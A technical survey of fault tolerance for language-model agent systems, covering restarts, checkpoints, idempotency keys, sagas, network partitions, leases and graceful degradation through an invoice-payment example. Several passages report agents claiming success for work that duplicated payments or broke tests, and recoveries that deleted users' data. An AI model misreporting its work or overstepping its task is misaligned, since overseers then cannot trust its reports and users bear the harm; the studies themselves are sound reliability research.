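In many systems, a separate program called a supervisor handles restarts. The programming language Erlang, which Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, made this a standard design. The supervisor only starts workers, monitors them and replaces those that crash. If a worker crashes too often within a set period, the supervisor stops restarting it and passes the problem to its own supervisor, which might stop the work or switch to a simpler service. If one damaged scan crashes the company's agent every time, this limit prevents endless restarts and the scan goes to a clerk.

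A supervisor needs a rule for what to do when restarts fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes 58 failed runs in which a group of agents answered research questions. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter returned an error that stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. These wrong answers were harder to notice than a crash would have been.

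A supervisor that watches only for crashes will miss an agent that is stuck. In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) had a second agent read the first one's log to judge whether it was making progress. In a test on a long file-checksum task, the second agent found the first one slow, worked out from the log which files were finished, and completed the rest with code that ran 290 times as fast. The test covered only one task, and repeating a checksum would have done no harm. A second agent that takes over payments while the first is still running could pay twice.

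### Checkpoints, logs and replay

A restarted agent has lost its working context, so it needs a saved copy of its progress. A checkpoint is such a saved state. Frequent checkpoints take time, and rare ones mean more lost work after a crash. If saving takes C seconds and happens every T seconds, it costs a share C/T of the running time. A crash loses T/2 seconds of work on average, which costs a further share T/(2M). The sum is smallest at

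T = √(2CM)

an approximation that John Young published in 1974. With C = 5 seconds and a crash every 10 hours (36,000 seconds), the agent should save every 600 seconds, and the total cost is about 1.7% of its time.

This interval suits calculations but not payments. If the agent handles one invoice a minute, a crash makes it redo five invoices on average. The month's 1,000 invoices take about 17 hours, during which the agent crashes 1.7 times on average, so it would repeat about 8 payments a month.

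Databases avoid this with a write-ahead log, in which they record each intended change before making it. After a crash, the database reads the log and either completes or reverses each unfinished change. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that this method requires every change to have a known format and a known way to reverse it, whereas an agent's action may be an arbitrary piece of code. In their system, an agent also writes each intended action to a shared log before carrying it out. After a crash, the agent examines its surroundings to find out how far the last action got. They say it is hard to guarantee that this investigation will leave the system in a clean state.

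The other classical use of a log is replay, in which a restarted program repeats its steps from the last checkpoint with the same inputs to reach the same state. This works only if each step gives the same result as before, but according to *Chronicle* (2026), re-running a language model agent rarely reproduces what it did, even when the model always picks its most likely next word. Rounding in the calculations varies from run to run, and the tools may return different data.

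Replay for agents must reuse the model's logged outputs instead of calling the model again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives the conditions for this to work. The program around the model must behave the same way each time, and the log must contain every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agent's state. During replay, the program returns a logged result only after checking that the request matches the original. The model does not have to be deterministic, because the program doesn't call it until replay reaches the end of the log.

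### Paying invoice 412 twice

Even with a log, a crash can make the agent repeat or skip an action in the outside world. Suppose the agent pays invoice 412 and then records the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, the payment is missing from the log, and the restarted agent pays again. Recording the payment first does not help, because a crash before paying means the supplier is never paid. If 6 of the 60 seconds spent on each invoice fall between paying and recording, a tenth of the crashes cause a double payment, or about one every six months.

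An idempotency key closes the gap. An idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times, and the key makes a payment behave that way:

1. Before paying, the program around the agent logs the full request, including a unique key.
2. It sends the request with the key to the bank.
3. The bank pays and stores the key with the result.
4. The agent crashes before the result reaches the log.
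5. After the restart, the program finds a request with no result and sends it again with the same key.
6. The bank recognises the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

This method fails if the restarted model rewrites the request with a new key, because the bank then treats it as a new payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank that detected duplicates by key. The agent paid a second time in all 10 trials in which it was restored to a checkpoint after paying, and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

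Deriving the key from the request's content also fails. A restarted model may write the supplier's name or the payment reference differently, which changes the key. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier would also get the same key, and the bank would refuse the second. The safest key comes from something the model cannot change, such as the invoice's entry number in the company's log. A second bill for the same goods would get its own entry and its own key, so the key does not protect against the five misleading invoices.

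Even a stable key does not show whether a payment went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) deliberately caused faults and found no repeated effects when actions kept the same identity and the receiving service checked it. But uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain without a step to query the service about what had happened. If a supplier withdraws invoice 412 during the crash, the company should not send the payment again to find out whether the first one arrived.

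### Model, surrounding software or tool

Strong models already recognize that a request may have succeeded even if no reply came back. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) examines whether this is enough to prevent duplicate actions, or whether the surrounding software or the tool has to prevent them. The study ran 25,930 tests with nine models, using simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work. Li injected faults into the services and counted every effect in a record the agents could not see.

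When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models caused duplicates in just 0.5% of cases, because they checked whether the action had happened before retrying. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18%. But when a request was still in transit and took effect later, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of cases. The agents checked, found nothing, and sent the request again, and both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, and the agents received no error message.

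Li proved that checking whether a request took effect cannot solve the problem of late requests. When a request times out, it may be lost or only delayed, and every check gives the same result in both cases until the delayed request takes effect. An agent that eventually resends a lost request will therefore also resend one that is delayed long enough, and the action will happen twice. Fischer and colleagues' impossibility proof similarly relies on the inability to tell a crashed member from a slow one.

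Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour before checking prevented duplicates in 84% of cases, and tasks took 50 minutes on average. Using keys on every tool, with a program to attach them, prevented duplicates in 94% of cases, and tasks took 1.5 minutes on average.

At first, only two of the eleven kinds of action that could cause duplicates accepted a key. Li then let all of them accept one and changed nothing else. Across four models, the share of cases with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%:

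| What went wrong | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys on every tool |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service reported an error but had acted | 21% | 6% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The request took effect late | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. No duplicates occurred in the 432 late-request cases where the agent resent the request with its original key.

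The surrounding software made little difference when it left decisions to the model. Three commercial agent programs and a minimal one had similar rates of duplicate actions with the same models. Software that automatically retried failed requests lowered the share of faulty cases in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, because it could repeat an action before the error reached the model.

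A safety layer can also make a careful model less cautious. Li tested a program that told the model it would check for completed actions before any retry. With this program, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help in 3% of late-request cases instead of 12%. Its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% because the program could not detect requests in transit either. In 90% of all cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

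Li's agents did not crash, so they kept their context and could copy the key from the first attempt. An agent restored from an earlier checkpoint has lost that key, which probably explains why the same remedy failed in the trials of Zheng and colleagues. Even without a crash, weaker models may not reuse keys. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, in which asking the model to supply its own identifiers did not noticeably reduce harm because it gave the same operation a new identifier. The paper also cites an experiment with injected crashes in which 29 of 66 recoveries used new keys. The keys should therefore come from ordinary code, which can attach the same one to every attempt.

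### Frameworks that resume and repeat

Many developers leave recovery to an agent framework, a software package that runs agents and saves their progress. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Claude Code, and found public reports of repeated or leftover effects for every one. None guaranteed that an action in the outside world would happen exactly once. These user reports don't measure how often the problem occurs.

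Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, provides direct tests. Khan first wrote down six rules for resuming interrupted work:

- Work continues from the last recorded state.
- No action takes effect twice.
- If someone deliberately returns to a decision and answers it differently, the new answer counts.
- The framework stores only valid states.
- One approval permits one action.
- The choice of what to repeat depends only on the stored record.

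A program checked that a model of correct behaviour satisfies all six in every state it can reach, more than seven million in the largest version, and a separate proof covers models of any size. This establishes that the rules are compatible with each other. Whether a framework obeys them is a matter for tests, and Khan ran them on five frameworks, using simple programs in place of language models:

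| Framework | Completed work after a crash or restore |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Repeated after a crash, but not after a pause for human approval |
| CrewAI | Repeated, although the documentation promises otherwise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated in one mode, as the documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph | Not repeated, because the framework could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
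| AutoGen AgentChat | Not repeated when the test restored a saved state twice |

The pydantic-graph result preserves safety but not liveness. The CrewAI result is the most dangerous for payments. In one test, the framework's saved total was correct after recovery, but a separate record showed that the action had happened twice, so a company that checked only the framework's state would find nothing wrong.

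Khan also killed a LangGraph program after each of the five points at which it saved data. When killed after any of the first four, the program repeated completed work on restart. Approved actions could also be repeated. When 16 processes resumed the same paused task at once, all 16 usually carried out the action, because LangGraph marked the approval as used only after the step had finished. An added check that claimed the approval in a shared store before the step began let one process through and refused the rest.

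Since these tests involved no language model, better models would not fix the faults.

### Harm other than duplicates

Trofimov and Novikov measured what happens when agents recover from natural failures instead of injected ones. They used recorded runs on AppWorld, where agents write short programs that call several services. Sometimes a program fails after some of its calls have taken effect, and the agent rewrites it and runs it again.

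The researchers sampled 200 failures and confirmed that earlier calls had changed the stored data in 145 of them. They could judge the outcome of 143, and in 30 of these the recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate of lasting harm at about 25%, with an interval from 16% to 34%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an action, 4 deleted data the user already had (such as the contents of a shopping cart), and 6 made a new mistake (such as ordering the wrong product).

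A monitor for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harm. A rule that made the services refuse any call with the same content as an earlier one could have blocked every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. It would also have matched calls that the task required in 30 cases, for example when an agent had to put a product back in the cart after a failed order.

These results come mainly from one simulated shopping service and from models released before 2026. Trofimov and Novikov note that some of the wrong orders might have happened without the earlier failure. Still, the findings show that recovery needs limits on what an agent may change as well as protection against repeated actions.

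### Undoing an agent's work and undoing its effects

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state, but the money stays with the supplier. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, a proposal released in October 2026 ahead of publication, distinguish three places where a group of agents keeps state:

| Where the state is | Example | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
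| In the agent | Its context and draft files | Restore a snapshot, or replay logged outputs |
| In the coordinating program | The list of assigned invoices | Restore the program's own records |
| In outside systems | A bank payment or an email | Cancel it before it takes effect, or compensate for it |

One proposal gives each task an identifier, from which ordinary code derives the keys for all its actions. The coordinating program would log every model output and tool response, and a replayed task would read them from the log up to the point of failure. The program would also log what each task read and changed, so that it could undo a failed task and the work that depended on it while other tasks continued. The proposal's experiments concern agents that edit the same code in parallel and do not test the recovery design.

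Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the saga in 1987 for effects that a program cannot erase. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each step Tᵢ that may need undoing with a compensating action Cᵢ. Either all the steps complete, or the job stops after step Tⱼ and the system runs Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ to counteract the completed steps in reverse order.

To process an invoice, a system might reserve the amount in the budget, pay the supplier, email a confirmation and close the purchase order. If the last step fails because the order was cancelled, the system emails a correction, asks for the money back and releases the budget. This doesn't fully undo the earlier steps, since the supplier has received two confusing emails and may refuse to return the money. It is therefore better to check the order first and leave the payment, the hardest step to undo, until the other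 steps can no longer fail. Compensating actions also need keys, because a crash in the middle of a refund could cause a second refund.

A saga requires someone to write the compensating actions in advance, but an agent often chooses its steps as it goes. It could also invent the compensating actions, but the deletions Trofimov and Novikov observed suggest this is risky. Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services treat each action as tentative until the agent confirms it. If a bank held a payment for an hour, for example, the company could cancel a duplicate before any money moved.

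### When the agent restarts with the same mistake

Replay restores all of the agent's decisions exactly, including any wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimated how often this matters by tracing the original error in 95 failed runs. The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. Returning the agent to the moment before the mistake would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have run into it again.

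In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents had information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of those. In 34 runs the agents responded in some way, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the wrong belief. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption behind it.

A language model made these judgements, and no human checked a sample. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the study covers only the first half of the problem, restoring the agent. Nobody re-ran the agents, so the study's estimates of what a restore would have achieved are also judgements.

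How the agent resumes should therefore depend on what caused the failure. After a lost connection or a power cut, the program should replay the logged outputs, because nothing was wrong with the decisions. After a wrong decision, the agent has to return to a point before the mistake and continue with something added to its input, such as the evidence it ignored. If the mistake involved a second bill for the same goods, that evidence would be the log entry for the first payment.

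## Running agents on separate machines and environments

A log entry helps a restarted agent only if the agent can still read it. If the log, the agent and its spare are all on one server, a burnt-out power supply makes all three unavailable, and recovery cannot begin until someone repairs the server. Engineers therefore put copies on separate machines. The group then survives more kinds of failure, but its members have to coordinate over a network that can also fail.

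### Failure domains

A failure domain is a set of parts that one event can take down together. For a group of agents, five kinds matter most:

| Failure domain | Example of an event | What survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The agent's program crashes | Another process on the same machine |
| Machine | A power supply burns out | A process on another machine |
| Site | A cable fault cuts the power to a data centre | A machine in another data centre |
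| Model provider | A routing error blocks all requests | An account with another provider |
| Model family | A document misleads every copy of the model | For some errors, a different model or another source of data |

Failure domains can be larger than they look. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in October a damaged underground cable cut the main power to one of Google's three data-centre zones in London, and some services had problems for about six hours. A copy in another zone was the right precaution against that outage, but it might not have been enough in March, when drone strikes disrupted several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at once.

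Sites can also share software and settings. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 severe incidents in services that run language models into infrastructure failures, wrong model configurations, faults in the program that runs the model, and operational failures. A second data centre helps when the first loses power, but it will probably fail too if both load the same wrong configuration.

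The last two rows of the table are separate domains. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, so a user who switches between them can keep working when one has an outage but is still exposed to the model's mistakes. A user who reaches two model families through one gateway avoids some shared mistakes but loses access to both when the gateway fails.

### Two providers and one dependency

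Suppose the company can send each request to either of two model providers, and each provider works 99.5% of the time. With only one of them, the company would be without a model for about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, at least one works

1 − 0.005² = 99.9975%

of the time, which leaves about 13 minutes a year without a model.

Now suppose that both providers rely on the same network service, that this service is down 0.2% of the time, and that its downtime makes up part of each provider's 0.5%. While the shared service is running, each provider works 0.995/0.998 = 99.7% of the time. At least one provider is then available for

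0.998 × (1 − 0.003²) = 99.799%

of the time, and the company is without a model for almost 18 hours a year. Further providers behind the same service could not raise the figure above 99.8%.

A dependency of this kind failed on 18 November 2025. An outage at Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, took ChatGPT offline and reportedly also disrupted Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows and doubled the size of the bot-detection file that the query produced. Cloudflare copied this file to every machine in its network, where the software accepted at most 200 entries and crashed on a longer list. Most traffic was flowing again after three hours and ten minutes,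 over 14 times the 13 minutes a year in the calculation for independent providers.

Cloudflare was moving its customers between two versions of the software at the time, and both read the bad file. The new version crashed and returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked real people. Later that day, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard for most of an hour. If all of the company's agents resumed at once after an outage, they could overload the bank's web service in the same way, so each should wait a random time first.

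On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceX (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026), so a shared cause is plausible for Claude and Grok, but none of the companies has confirmed one. Duke University's IT office first reported in its status notice *AI* (2026) that OpenAI's services were down, and later added that Claude had problems too. Whatever the cause, users who switched between the two gained little until Claude recovered about an hour later.

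Outages have become more common. Ookla, a network-testing company, counted the days on which users of four AI apps reported more than ten times the usual number of problems. It found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude (ICTbusiness, *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*). Growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

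### What separate machines leave in place

Copies of an agent on separate machines have the same model weights, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. Separate hardware makes it less likely that they all crash at once, but it doesn't reduce the mistakes they share. Giving the agents separate data sources and tools can remove some of those mistakes.

Suppose the company pays only when two agents approve the same payment, and a clerk handles the rest. If both agents read the same documents, both are wrong on about 5.2 invoices a month. Suppose also that 4 of the 5 misleading documents are second bills for goods already paid for. If the second agent also looks up each supplier in the bank's statements, it objects to nearly all of those 4. Both agents are then wrong on only about 1.3 invoices a month, and the clerk gets about 33 cases instead of 29. The result would be the same if both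 agents ran on the same machine.

Giving agents different tools helps in a similar way. If they all use the same converter and it drops minus signs, they will all read a credit as a charge, whichever model they run on. An agent that reads the scanned image directly avoids that error, though it may misread the image.

### When the network splits

A network partition splits machines into groups that cannot reach each other, although every machine still works. Suppose a company runs agents in Frankfurt and Dublin, each site has a copy of the payment log, and the link between them fails. Someone in Dublin puts invoice 412 on hold. A minute later, an agent in Frankfurt checks whether it may pay that invoice. Because the hold cannot reach Frankfurt, the system there can either answer from its outdated copy or give no answer until the link returns.

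During a network partition, a system cannot guarantee both consistency, meaning that every read returns the latest completed write, and availability, meaning that every request to a working machine gets an answer. Eric Brewer proposed this in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002.

A protocol that needs a majority, such as Raft, stays consistent during a network partition because the smaller side stops making decisions while the larger side continues. The placement of members therefore determines which site failures the group can survive. With three members in Frankfurt and two in Dublin, the group survives the loss of Dublin but not of Frankfurt. With two in Frankfurt, two in Dublin and one at a third site, it survives the loss of any single site because at least three of the five members remain.

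The company can also make a different choice for each kind of action. Agents on both sides of a partition can keep reading invoices and drafting verdicts, because conflicting drafts are easy to sort out later, but payments have to wait for a majority.

Even when the network works, an agent's context acts like an out-of-date copy of the log. An agent that read the log ten minutes ago may rely on the old entries, so ordinary code should check the log again just before the payment goes out.

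### Two machines in charge

Asking a majority before every small step is slow, so systems often give one machine the right to act for a limited time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described this arrangement, called a lease, in 1989. The holder of a 60-second lease, for example, must renew it within that time to keep acting. If the holder stops responding, the others wait for the lease to expire and then give it to another machine, without needing to know whether the old holder crashed or is only slow.

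A lease fails if the old holder does not notice that its time is up:

1. Agent A has 40 seconds left on its lease and asks its model for a final verdict on invoice 412.
2. The model takes three minutes to reply.
3. The lease expires and agent B receives it. B finds a problem with the invoice and puts it on hold.
4. A's model replies "pay", and A sends the payment.

Engineers call it split brain when two machines act as leader at once. If A checks its lease again before paying, the risk is smaller but remains, because A's machine can also stall between the check and the payment. An idempotency key does not help either, since no one has paid invoice 412 before.

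The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lease changes hands. If A's lease came with the number 33, B's comes with 34. Every request carries its sender's number, and the receiving system records the highest number so far and rejects any request with a lower one. B registers its number with that system before reading which payments have gone out. Once B has registered, A's payment fails. If B read the list first, A's payment could still go through after the reading and before the registration.

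Raft's term numbers do the same job inside a group, but the bank is outside the group and probably does not check tokens. The company can send all payments through its own small program that checks them, and give only that program the bank's credentials.

A short lease lets a replacement take over quickly after a crash but can expire during a slow model call. Ordinary code can renew the lease while the model works, but the renewals show only that the code is running, so an agent stuck in a loop could hold the lease forever. The code therefore also needs to limit the total time an agent can hold the lease.

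### Stragglers and backup tasks

A straggler is a member so slow that it holds up the rest. Splitting a job into more tasks makes stragglers more likely. If a job has 100 tasks and each has a 1% chance of landing on a slow machine, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, and the whole job has to wait for it.

MapReduce, a system that Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat of Google described in a 2004 paper, divides large calculations among many machines. When a job is nearly finished, the coordinating program reduces delays from slow machines by starting a second copy of every task still running and using whichever copy finishes first. In the example above, a task is now late only if both copies run on slow machines, so the chance that any of the 100 tasks is late falls to about 1%. The extra copies increase the computing used by a few percent. When Dean and Ghemawat turned them off in a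 test that sorted a terabyte of data, the job took 44% longer.

Backup copies suit agents less well than MapReduce tasks. They help when the machine is slow, but not when the question is hard, because a second agent will probably take just as long. A MapReduce task only produces files, and the system keeps one copy of the result. An agent may email a supplier or make a payment as it works, and a second copy could do so again. A company can safely run two copies of the step that judges an invoice, as long as only one verdict leads to a payment. Taking the earliest answer also favours agents that skip their checks, which is one reason Aegean waits for several matching answers before stopping early.

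### How teams compare with the theory

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether the classical overheads of distributed work also appear in teams of language model agents. Teams of one to five agents wrote a mathematics library, a data analysis or a program that draws graphics. All agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job consisted of 20 small Python functions, each with its own tests, in a shared set of files. The researchers ran every condition five times.

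They varied how many of the functions formed a chain, in which each depends on the one before. The theoretical yardstick was Amdahl's law, from 1967. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Type of job | Functions in the chain | p | Limit with five agents | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 10 |
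| Mixed | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions to agents in advance. Extra agents sped up highly parallel jobs the most, mixed jobs less, and serial jobs hardly at all, as the law predicts. The speedup on highly parallel jobs was about 2.2, well below the limit for larger teams, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

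Amdahl's law is only a rough guide here because it assumes that no other work happens while the serial part runs. In these jobs, other agents could write independent functions during that time. If half of a job is serial, the law limits two equally fast agents to a speedup of 1.33, but they could in principle finish in half the time if one worked through the serial chain while the other did the rest.

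In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and sent each other messages. The median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when work was assigned, so these teams were usually slower than one agent working alone. They also had a median of 19 test failures along the way, compared with 4. Agents overwrote each other's files or started on a function before the ones it relied on existed. A lock kept two agents from writing to the same file at once, but it could not stop one from replacing another's finished work later. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first function in the same round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to use three. A lease on each function, granted by the coordinating program, would presumably have prevented the duplicate claims.

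The agents spent much of their effort talking. In one run with Gemini, 45% of replies, such as offers of help and congratulations to the agent still at work, contributed nothing. A Claude agent reported that it was blocked 13 rounds in a row.

Letting agents choose their own work reduced the effect of stragglers, because faster agents could pick up unfinished functions. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much longer the slowest agent took in each round than the average. The median gap was 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own work and 2.64 seconds when they did not. The agents divided the remaining work among themselves instead of deliberately duplicating it as MapReduce's backup tasks do. The second or so saved per round did not make up for the time lost to conflicts and messages.

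On serial jobs with assigned work, teams used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. In teams that assigned their own work, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

The comparison probably makes the self-assigned teams look better than they were. The researchers excluded runs that hit the limit on rounds and retried them up to twice, and only self-assigned teams needed retries (60 for GPT-5.2, 26 for Claude and 5 for Gemini). The agents themselves also reported when a function was complete, and the program did not check that it passed its tests.

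The study did not test fault tolerance. The researchers did not crash an agent, cut a connection or plant a wrong answer, and they list such faults as a subject for future work. A single program directed all the agents, so the study also provides little evidence about teams spread over several machines.

### Conflicts over shared files

Assigning work in advance doesn't prevent every conflict. Mraz and colleagues gave agents four repair jobs on existing software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and worker. In one job, the agents had to remove an outdated setting from Django, a package for building websites. One agent deleted the setting, and three others then updated the code that used it. Two of the three changed the same test file, and one version silently replaced the other. One agent also relied on a stored value that the first agent had deleted, a dependency the plan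 didn't list. Every agent reported success, and the fault appeared only when the finished program failed its tests.

The researchers compared several ways of ordering the work, averaging over five runs. Running the tasks in sequence produced no errors. Running them in parallel, with each waiting only for the tasks named in the plan, cut the time by about 40% but broke the program. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan produced a correct result and was still 1.23 times as fast as working in sequence, with about the same number of tokens.

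To undo failed work, Mraz and colleagues propose logging what each task reads and changes, and this log could also prevent such conflicts. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, and the coordinating program would run one before the other. Databases have long applied this rule to their records. It is harder to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance which files an agent will open. The Django plan was repaired only after a failed attempt revealed which files its tasks would open.

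Parallel work can still help when conflicts are easy to repair. On the simplest of the four jobs, whose description already named the relevant files, uncoordinated agents were up to 2.4 times as fast and about 26% cheaper, because later agents fixed the mistakes of earlier ones.

### Agents on mixed devices

Symphony (Ji Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed for small models on consumer graphics cards. The agents share a record of what each can do. An agent with a subtask announces it, compares the replies and picks a suitable partner. A weighted vote then combines the answers from several plans. The main results are accuracy gains on reasoning questions, which do not show what happens when a machine disconnects during a task.

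Many experiments simulate a group of agents with different skills by running one model everywhere and telling each agent in its prompt which skills it has. Chen and colleagues, who used Symphony as a baseline for MeshHeal, tested five models and found that such prompts did not reliably limit the agents, which often solved problems outside their assigned skills. A system could therefore send every task to the wrong agent and still score well. Chen and colleagues instead gave each agent a strong model for its assigned skills and a weak one for everything else, so that a wrong choice of agent lowered the score.

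In MeshHeal, a task starts at a random agent. An agent with none of the relevant skills passes the task on, one with some of them does its part and forwards the rest, and one that can complete the remainder gives the final answer. Even in large networks with few links, accuracy was about the same as when every agent could reach every other. However, Chen and colleagues left crashes to future work. If an agent crashed while holding a task, the task could be lost unless another machine had a copy.

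## Graceful degradation and how it is tested

When an agent crashes and no other machine has a copy of its task, the group cannot hide the loss. The group can stop, continue with errors, or do less. Graceful degradation means doing less in planned steps, so that the remaining work stays correct as parts fail.

Fault tolerance traditionally aims to restore a program to its original specification, but Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2019) point out in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* that this is sometimes impossible. For example, a vote among three agents cannot mask two matching wrong answers. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) note that more parts sometimes fail at once than the designers assumed, and the system may then become completely unavailable unless someone has planned a reduced service.

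### Specifications that weaken in steps

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, showed how to write down the ways a program may degrade. Designers list the conditions the program relies on and attach a specification to each set of conditions. While all the conditions hold, the program meets its preferred specification. When a site crashes or the network splits, a weaker specification applies, which also permits behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". For example, a queue that normally hands out its oldest item may hand out the oldest item that no other program has locked. Herlihy and Wing call this collection of specifications a relaxation lattice.

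The drawback is its size. According to the lecture slides *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems*, designers have to specify a response for every combination of conditions. Four conditions have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024.

A degradation ladder is a simpler version in which designers order a few modes from full service down to a stop and decide, for each condition, how far the system must step down if that condition fails. The system then runs in the lowest mode that any failed condition requires, so four conditions need only four decisions.

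### A ladder for the invoices

Suppose the company has two agents from different model families judge each invoice, and ordinary code pays when they agree. Its ladder could look like this:

| Mode | What still happens | Trigger for stepping down to it | Condition for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | The program pays every invoice that both agents approve | – | – |
| Payments below a limit | One agent judges, and the program pays only invoices under 1,000 euros | One of the two agents stops answering or fails its test invoices | The agent judges 20 test invoices correctly in a row |
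| Matching without paying | Agents draft verdicts, and no money moves | The bank stops answering, or the payment log loses its majority | The program has compared the bank's statement with the log |
| Queue for a person | Invoices wait for a clerk, with the earliest due date first | Neither agent is usable | A clerk approves a trial batch |

The 1,000-euro limit caps the cost of a mistake while there is no second verdict to catch it. If the system kept paying everything on one agent's verdict, it would look the same from outside but make more wrong payments.

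The system switches to a reduced mode after one clear signal but needs more evidence to return to normal, because switching down unnecessarily delays a few payments, while returning too early can send money to the wrong place. Requiring more evidence to return also stops the system from switching back and forth when a connection keeps failing and recovering.

A circuit breaker can supply some of these signals. It is a small piece of ordinary code, named after the electrical device, that Michael Nygard popularised in 2007. It counts failed calls to a service and, after five in a row, for example, it "opens" and rejects further calls immediately, so the agents do not wait for timeouts or add load to a bank service that is already failing. After a minute it allows one trial call, and it closes again if that call succeeds. The trial should only read data, such as the account balance, because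 a payment that times out may still go through.

Load shedding suits a system that still works but has too little capacity. It drops or delays the least important tasks so that the others finish on time. The company's agents could handle invoices due this week and leave the rest.

The queue for a person is a fail-safe stop, like that of the Ariane 5 ground control system.

### Expected output over the possible fault states

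Availability counts a system as either working or not, so it can't distinguish between levels of degraded service. *Performability* (Meyer, 1992) illustrates the problem with a telephone network. Engineers measure the network's performance assuming that nothing has failed, and its reliability by whether the share of completed calls stays above some threshold. Neither measure captures a fault that loses calls but leaves the share above the threshold. Meyer's alternative, performability, was first applied to aircraft control computers being built for NASA, which could drop their least critical tasks after losing hardware.

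Performability measures how much a system accomplishes over a period, including the time it spends partly broken. In one common form, each state q has a reward rate r(q), the value the system produces per unit of time in that state. If the system spends a share π(q) of its time in state q, its expected output is

Σ π(q) r(q)

Suppose 80% of the company's invoices are below the limit. Suppose also that an invoice the agents have matched but not paid counts half as much as a paid one, because the clerk only has to release the money, and that a queued invoice counts as zero.

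| Mode | Share of time | Value per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | 95% | 1 |
| Payments below a limit | 2.5% | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Matching without paying | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| Queue for a person | 1% | 0 |

The expected output is 0.95 + 0.0225 + 0.0075 = 98%. Availability would be 95% or 99%, depending on whether the two middle modes count as working.

Meyer defines performability as the full probability distribution of what a system accomplishes, because an average can hide rare but severe failures. A system that completes 98% of its work every month has the same average as one that completes all of it for 49 months and none in the fiftieth, but only the second misses a 95% target, in one month out of 50.

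### A telescope with four levels

A solar telescope at Ganyu in eastern China has run with such a ladder since April 2026. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe three agents that look for clouds, damaged images and solar flares. A central language model weighs their advice and chooses the next observation. The station is remote and its network connection unreliable, so the system has four levels:

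- At level 0, all agents reason with a language model on a remote server.
- At level 1, the three observing agents send plain data summaries without using a model, and a smaller model on site, Qwen3.6-27B, makes the decisions.
- At level 2, the rule-based scheduler that had already run the telescope for two and a half years takes over.
- At level 3, people operate the telescope by hand.

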